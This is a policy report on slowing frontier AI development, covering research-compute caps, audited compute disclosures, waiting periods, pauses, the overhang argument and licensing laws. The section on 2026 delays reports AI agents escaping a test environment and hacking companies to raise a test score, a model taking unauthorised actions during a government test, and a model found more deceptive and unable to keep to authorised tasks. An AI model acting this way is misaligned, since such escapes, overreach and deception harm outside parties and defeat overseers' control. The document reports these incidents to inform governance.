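Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. Untested ideas are worth little, so a sensible company would also give its researchers about K times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Splitting METR's 80 per cent the same way gives 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. If compute grows with labour, methods could improve two to three times as fast with only two to three times the labour, so Cotra's tenfold figure is unnecessary.

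Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a company in Anthropic's position ought to have done, while METR saw internal compute data, most of which readers cannot see. The argument also assumes that each additional unit of research compute costs about the same as the last, and Tadepalli admits this is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post. But METR ruled out only training compute as the cause, so compute for experiments could still be the cause, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that ideas and compute were now the only things limiting the work.

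METR's and Tadepalli's accounts are closer than their percentages suggest. If AI help made the extra experiments worth running, then taking away the AI would remove most of the acceleration, as METR thinks, and taking away the extra compute would still remove a good part of it, as Tadepalli thinks. A government that wants to slow research needs to know how much taking away compute would slow it, and Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute.

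### Counting research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed plan for slowing capability research. Companies would publish regular accounts of how they use their computing power, called verified compute allocation disclosures, and an independent auditor would check them. The companies would then shift computing power away from capability research.

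A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours used and who started the job. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and datasets. Entries for jobs that use a model to answer questions would include the model, the number of tokens it handled and whether the output would go into later training. The log would link related jobs, so that an auditor who found an AI agent at work could trace the experiments it had launched. Since companies own several kinds of chip, they would convert chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.

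AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities at all would count as capability work, even if it also made models safer. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and all the AI labour that supports them. It also includes the part of customers' use that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean give an invented example of a company before and after a shift:

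| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, with customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research is hard to distinguish from other research, and Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition. Their broad rule removes most of the temptation to relabel useful work as safety work, but it also puts some real safety research under the cap. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tried to avoid drawing this line, which it expected regulators to find very difficult because companies know more than they do and most research mixes capability and safety work. It suggested requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 per cent,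 on safety research whose code and results they must publish. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which might make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

Dean and Larsen suggest on their proposal's website a disclosure every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. The company would pick these projects at random, giving larger ones a higher chance. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability went to capability research, the chance that none of the 30 projects would be capability research is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the mislabelled share were a fiftieth, the chance would be about 55 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at catching large-scale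 mislabelling, provided that the descriptions are honest enough to reveal it.

An auditor must also check that the log includes all the company's computing power. A company could rent chips under another name or have an outside firm run its experiments. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company with a cap of 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent. They want companies to be legally liable for false figures, for example by including the figures in financial disclosures, so that directors have their own reasons to check them.

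Some disclosure has started voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

### What a cap on research compute would slow

Tadepalli's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the share of compute for capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent, research compute falls to 0.30 of its former level. If labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.30^0.45, or about 58 per cent of its former rate. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and the compute they use counts towards the share. If AI did all the labour and that labour shrank in proportion to compute, progress would slow to about 30 per cent of its former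 rate. People still do some of the research, so the result should lie between the two.

| Share for capability research | Rate if labour is unchanged | Rate if labour shrinks with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 58% | 30% |
| 15% | 51% | 23% |

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the exponents well and a formula that fits small changes may not fit a cut of 70 per cent. Still, the table shows why a severe cut in compute might slow progress only moderately. A company would give up its least promising experiments first.

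A cap on research's share of compute also leaves total compute free to grow. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its computing power also grows fourfold a year, research compute under a 20 per cent limit would return to its original amount in about ten months. The limit would still cause delay, because research compute would be well below what the company would have used without it. But the company would earn money by using the freed chips to serve customers, and it could spend that money on more chips.

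Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems quickly build much better ones, by a year. That is about the delay one would expect from halving the speed of a process that would otherwise take a year. They think the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

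Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether extra safety research must reduce capability research. In Gan's economic model, a company can instead use compute that would have served its customers. If developing AI at full speed carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, using this compute for early safety research would reduce the chance to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The result depends on how much safety research can achieve, which nobody knows. This approach also wouldn't delay any capabilities, so anyone who wants more time would still need to restrict capability research.

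The cap would restrain leaders more than most proposals do. If it applied only to frontier developers, though, a follower with a quarter as many chips as a leader could do more capability research than the leader. The leader could use 15 per cent of its chips for that research, while the follower could use 66 per cent of its own, equivalent to 16.5 per cent of the leader's. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would still slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would help as long as the followers were mainly copying.

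### The waiting period

A waiting period would restrict which models companies can use for AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes one as part of a wider outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wants companies to slow down enough to keep control.

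Amodei argues that using AI to build AI covers a wide range of activities. Companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently, and a ban on all such help would be hard to justify. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, with no human understanding the process. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and may soon be possible. A waiting period separates the two based on how new the model is, so no one has to sort the activities.

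A simple calculation shows how the effect depends on the speed of progress. Suppose research would otherwise double in speed every year because of better AI help. Researchers who must use models at least w days old then work at 2^(−w/365) of the speed they could have had. If the doubling takes only 90 days, the same wait costs them much more:

| Wait | Research speed doubles every year | Research speed doubles every 90 days |
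|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% slower | 10% slower |
| 90 days | 16% slower | 50% slower |
| 9 months | 40% slower | 88% slower |

Slower research would also delay the next models, an effect the table does not include. The AI Futures Project, which suggested nine months, saw a political advantage in this pattern. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept the rule, because if they are right it will be only a small burden.

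Anthropic promised to start by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this wait is much shorter than Amodei recommends and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, the waits would gain 84 days in total. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

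Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would also prefer a pause, but considers the waiting period a good first step. Lifland modelled how far each version would delay two milestones, assuming that it began in January 2027 or lasted throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
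|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with a wide spread, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement. Lifland rightly adds that the short wait would at least give a company practice. It would also show whether Anthropic can keep a model out of its own research when it wants the results. But both Häggström's arithmetic and Lifland's model put the gain from 14-day waits at weeks or a few months, which is little time for the safety research the waits are supposed to allow.

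A waiting period would still leave developers several ways to use AI in their research. Researchers could keep using older models with as much compute as they liked. A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none was "significantly" more capable. It could also use a competitor's new model, if that was already on sale. If the rule covers only work inside the company, customers could get a new model before the company's own researchers do. Some of those customers might be competitors trying to catch up. During a 90-day wait, for example, a Chinese developer outside the rule could do research with a better Anthropic model than Anthropic's own staff were using.

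elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that a cap on research compute is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. The cap would slow research immediately, while the wait would do more later, once AI does most of the work. They would ideally combine the two. Amodei puts less faith in compute caps, and would rather let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

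### Restricting the search for better methods

Both rules slow the search for better algorithms by limiting experiments or AI help, but neither forbids finding one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that slowing this search matters more than delaying training runs, because a delay alone lets unused methods build up. Lifland also thinks that nearly every rule of this kind needs verified disclosures of how developers allocate their compute, since the obvious way to break one is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

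A government could go further and ban research on better algorithms inside companies, as MIRI's draft treaty would. The ban would have to cover very small projects, because Scher found that about half the innovations behind two well-known models came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A compute cap would do little to limit experiments of that size. If a company with a million such chips could use 15 per cent of them for research, it would have 150,000, enough to run more than 18,000 eight-chip experiments at once. The cap would have more effect on the next step, testing whether an idea works in a large model. This step may be the better one to limit, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains to methods whose advantage grows with scale.

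A narrower rule could prohibit a particular method, such as "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of text that people can read. Lifland classes a ban on neuralese as a safeguard, but the ban would also slow development if reasoning in readable text were less efficient. Auditors could look for a named method in a company's code, but they would have more trouble with a new method that had the same effect. The American and Soviet governments had similar trouble when they argued over whether the ABM Treaty covered lasers.

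Bans on nuclear explosions and missile flights lasted partly because the other side could detect violations from far away. Experiments with new training methods can't be detected that way, and a chip testing an algorithm looks much like one serving a customer. A cap on research compute is also a limit on a research budget. Gessert and Cover thought such budget limits were hardly workable because a rival could not see what had been cut. But computers can log their work in detail, so an auditor inside an AI company could see which projects had stopped, something nobody could have learned from a Soviet budget.

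The auditor's job would most resemble that of the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, who had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. Those inspectors could measure the missiles leaving the plant, but an auditor would have to read code and judge its purpose, and the company's staff would understand the code better and might change it the following week. Some of the work would leave no log, since researchers can develop ideas on paper or take them to another employer, although an idea is worth much less to them if they can't test it.

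## Pauses and delays

An auditor enforcing a cap on research has to decide what each job on a company's chips is for. A complete halt would make that easier, because most jobs would have to stop. But people use "pause" for four different measures, and several of them would let most research continue.

| Measure | What stops | What goes on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term halt | Training above a set size or capability | Smaller models, experiments, sales of existing models | On a set date |
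| Halt until a safety condition is met | Work on models judged dangerous | Work on safeguards, and often other research and sales | When the developer or a regulator finds the condition met |
| Pacing | Nothing completely | Training and research, at a lower rate | When someone relaxes the rule |
| One company's delay of one model | One training run or one release | The company's other research, and everything its competitors do | When the company decides |

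### Halts for a fixed term or until a condition is met

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limited the request to training models larger than GPT-4. Other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

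More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the leading companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop.

The letter therefore caused no visible delay, and even full compliance might not have delayed the frontier by much. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Companies that had not matched GPT-4 could have spent the six months catching up while complying. A halt of this kind restrains the leader first, the reverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a leader may need much longer than six months to prepare its next large model.

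In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement did not define when a model becomes superintelligent, so a developer could train one successor after another and honestly claim that none had reached that point. MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, shows how much an enforceable version would involve, including a low ceiling on training compute and a ban on some research. No government has adopted either proposal, so neither has delayed AI development.

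A halt can also depend on test results. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain research whenever a model fails. They would notify the other developers, who would stop related work too. All of them would then study the problem, add precautions, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The loosest of the paper's four versions is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Coordination addresses the main weakness of a company pausing alone, which is that its competitors keep going. But the scheme requires companies to look hard for failures that would stop their own research.

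On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Filing the suit did not stop any training. If the groups won, the order would bind the leading American developers but not foreign ones.

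### Asking for a slower rate

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their argument that society "may need the option to buy time", while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

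The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the letter's call for international coordination and describes it as preparation for a later slowdown. The letter can therefore delay capabilities only if somebody builds the tools for a slowdown and then uses them.

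According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China and seeking rules that would favour their own companies. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That question is awkward for signatories who run AI companies, such as Amodei. Their answer, that slowing down alone mostly hands a company's position to competitors, is reasonable for a long slowdown but less convincing for a short one.

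In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further than the letter and called on companies to slow down now. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Hassabis agreed with the direction but said parts of the plan needed another look.

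Supporters of pacing can agree on the word and still want different rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the proposals into three types:

- **Input limits** reduce the resources that go into development. The AI Futures Project's cap on research compute is an example.
- **Safety gates** block further development until a company meets a standard. Pachocki's "common limits" would work this way, as would a halt until a safety condition is met.
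- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress in a given period, whatever its source.

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also finds them fairly easy to game. A speed limit would be harder to get around, since gains from better methods or more reinforcement learning would count as much as gains from compute. It would also rule out runaway self-improvement without anyone having to define it. But it needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, and Fithian's work on time horizons showed that a popular scale falls far short of this. Leicht would combine all three types of limit in sequence.

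Leicht also separates pacing from safety law. A company could obey a limit on how fast it develops AI without meeting any safety standard, and a strict safety law might not slow a company that met its requirements quickly. For Leicht, this distinction gives people who favour rapid AI development a reason to support pacing. If AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians, they may take control of the industry, and a moderate limit now could prevent that.

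### What companies delayed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

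Some people in the industry credited the July letter for the pauses, but Altman told interviewers that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As in the scheme described in *Coordinated Pausing*, trouble with a model triggered these pauses, but each company acted after its own incidents and decided for itself when to resume.

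The companies used the time to add safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically stops the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The pauses probably had little effect on capabilities. Anthropic's pause fell within the period of acceleration that METR found at the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

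On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

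Customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer for a better model, but the decision kept a model with known faults off the market. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and could apply what it had learned to the next version, so the decision delayed public access much more than it delayed OpenAI's own development.

Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage, moving the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before it began. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary.

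Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model he used gives a slightly low figure. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the harm to Anthropic's position and Lifland was estimating the effect on capabilities.

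Delaying a training run by six weeks can set a company back by only a few days, because it can still run experiments and apply reinforcement learning to its existing models. If it loses two and a half days of progress in a 42-day delay, it has kept about 94 per cent of the progress it would otherwise have made. The postponed run also benefits from the wait. If methods improve sixfold a year and computing power grows fourfold, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 17 per cent more compute and get 23 per cent more out of each operation, making its effective compute about 44 per cent higher.

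The six-week delay may do more to limit the spread of AI capabilities than to slow their improvement. If Anthropic uses the time to secure the new model's weights, it will be harder for thieves to steal them for a competitor or a hostile government. That benefit would last long after the company had made up the lost time.

### The overhang argument

Lifland's estimate is an example of a general objection to pauses, which has four steps:

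1. Developers keep working during a pause.
2. The results, such as better methods, additional chips and unreleased models, stay useful until the pause ends.
3. Developers then use all of them at once.
4. Capability jumps to nearly the level it would have reached anyway, so the pause gains little time.

Many critics add that a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than steady progress because people have less time to adapt. The United States tested a ground-launched missile sixteen days after the INF Treaty's limits ended, which shows how quickly a stored capability can appear.

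How much work continues depends on the kind of pause. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have allowed almost everything except the largest training runs. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They could not train frontier models or run large experiments. But they might prepare training data for later use, and their engineers would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

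Different limits also leave companies with different reserves. Larsen and colleagues explain that a ceiling on models leaves unused algorithms, while a cap on research compute leaves chips that a company could quickly move back into research. Rules that keep new models out of AI research leave unused models.

A simple calculation shows how an overhang affects the time gained by a pause. Suppose the best models normally gain 10 points a year on some capability scale. A government freezes them for twelve months, but research continues at 80 per cent of its usual rate and developers store the results. The table shows how many months the freeze delays capabilities that would otherwise have arrived at various times after it began.

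| Capability due after | Limit ends at once | Limit rises by 20 points a year | Limit rises by 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 months | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12 |

If the government lifts the limit all at once, capability jumps by 8 points, or nearly ten months of normal progress. Later capabilities then arrive only 2.4 months late, so the overhang argument is right about them. But a capability that was one month away when the freeze began still arrives eleven months late, which matters a great deal if it is dangerous. If the government instead raises the limit at the normal rate of progress, the full year's delay lasts as long as the government controls the pace.

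This supports the AI Futures Project's reply that the time gained early may be worth more than the time lost to faster progress later, and that governments can lift a limit gradually. The reply is weaker where a limit is likely to end suddenly, as might happen if a company abandons a voluntary promise or a new government repeals a law. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company leaving a limit on pretraining could grow very quickly and return close to its original trend.

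In the AI Futures Project's modelled trajectories, a constant cap on research's share of compute, unlike a waiting period, adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project considers later time more valuable, because the dangers are then greater and the models can do more of the safety work. But extra time early on also helps if a company can't yet protect its models from theft or copying, because staying longer at a lower level leaves competitors less to take.

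### What the time is for

Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend it on alignment.

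Amodei changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face breach. The breach did little damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

The argument about 2023 is fairly strong for research on the models themselves but weaker for institutions. Governments did not need more capable models to start training auditors, tracking chips or working out how to verify a slowdown. In July 2026, the employees who signed the letter still considered such tools missing. A six-month halt would not have produced all of them, but work on them could have begun three years earlier.

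In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities: restraining AI development, making new levels of capability safe, and estimating how risky they are. Restraint gives the other two time to improve. People who want to slow down disagree mainly about how much time is needed.

The repairs of summer 2026 took weeks, and Amodei wants a year or two for alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and doubts that researchers are close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

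In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more skeptical of Anthropic than of the schedule. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will draw its competitors into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages the others to do the same, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate.

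Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and Lifland therefore disagree more about whether the evidence already justifies stopping than about whether stopping could ever be right.

The best argument against any slowdown is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei expects that AI will be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is right, many people could die because of a one-year delay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent safety evaluators but told the industry that it also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". China's foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings as fearmongering.

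Whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its risks depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI at full speed and how much slowing down would reduce that danger. In an illustration from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending with AI irreversibly in control, and careful regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers that to about 40 per cent. Anyone who accepts figures like these will think a year's delay is a small sacrifice. Someone who puts the danger near 1 per cent, or thinks extra time would hardly reduce it, will see mostly the drawbacks.

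Competition with China affects how long a slowdown could last, but in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the US has room to slow down somewhat because it has about nine times as much computing power as China. Leicht rejects an outright pause because a country that stopped might later have to resume from a worse position. Leicht's *Threading the Needle* (March 2026) had earlier called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

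Leicht nevertheless expects faster progress or further incidents to lead the American government to try to slow AI before long, with or without an agreement with China. If officials have no careful method ready by then, Leicht thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new model releases.

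## Licensing, approval and export controls

A government needs legal power over a dangerous AI model to stop it without shutting down the whole company. Licensing would provide that power in advance by requiring companies to get permission before they train or release a model. Going ahead without permission would be illegal even if no harm followed.

People sometimes use "licensing" to describe weaker rules. Registration requires a company to tell the government who it is and what it is building. Reporting requires it to disclose things such as test results and accidents. Liability makes it pay for any harm that results. These rules may make a company more careful, but they don't let an official refuse it permission to proceed.

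Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a true licence in 2023, in a one-page framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The licence conditions all concern a company's procedures, so a well-run company could meet them and still train a model of any capability.

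### What needs permission, and on what evidence

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold no longer identifies the strongest models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 releases stayed below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, noticed the problem when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. One of these, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at programming.

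Compute is also hard to define in law. When a training run fails and has to restart, for example, the law must specify whether the lost operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a company uses a model covered by the rules to discover a better design, then trains a new model so efficiently that the rules don't cover it.

A threshold based on measured capability would target what people fear more directly, but a model can't be measured before it exists, so a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of the previous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to companies rather than models, based for example on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. Such rules would cover everything a large developer does, including work on models that fall below any compute threshold.

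The law also has to assign the burden of proof. Under a licence, the company has to show that its model is safe enough, and it cannot proceed while officials are undecided. If officials only have the power to block a model, they have to show that it is too dangerous, and the company can proceed until they do. Given today's methods for judging danger, officials could often be undecided.

### Why a licence for release is not enough

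Requiring approval to sell a model does not by itself stop the developer from using it internally. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and applies for permission to sell it, and the regulator refuses in April. Both before and after the refusal, the company can use the model to write code, plan experiments and generate training data for its successor. It does lose sales revenue that it could have spent on chips.

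OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar effect to a refused release licence, because it restricted public access to the model much more than it slowed the company's own development.

A release licence can still prevent harm, since most misuse requires access to a model. But it could also widen the leading developer's advantage, because competitors cannot distil an unreleased model or use it for research.

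A licence would have to cover both training and internal use to limit capability. Covering training alone would not limit the gains developers get by letting existing models reason for longer or running many copies together.

### Which rules could stop a model

Few of the rules in force or under discussion in December 2026 reach that far.

| Rule | Status | Applies to | Power to stop a release | Power to stop training or internal use |
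|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, within the EU | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Models above 10²⁶; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | No explicit power | No explicit power |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies that signed | No | No |
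| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Models above 10²⁶ | Only if the developer avoids federal testing | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Yes | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Models above 10²⁶; more duties for big spenders | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency |
| Amodei's principles | Outline for a law | Frontier models | Yes | Yes |

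The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply, and can make it restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw the model altogether. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a company could keep a withdrawn model in its own laboratory and use it to build the next one.

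SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) is mainly a transparency law. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured.

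None of these duties allows California to stop a model, but the law does require a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company's framework commits it to stop training at some level of risk, carrying on would break the law. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

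New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version closely follows California's law, which has no such ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The duties could still grow, because New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements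 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

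The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

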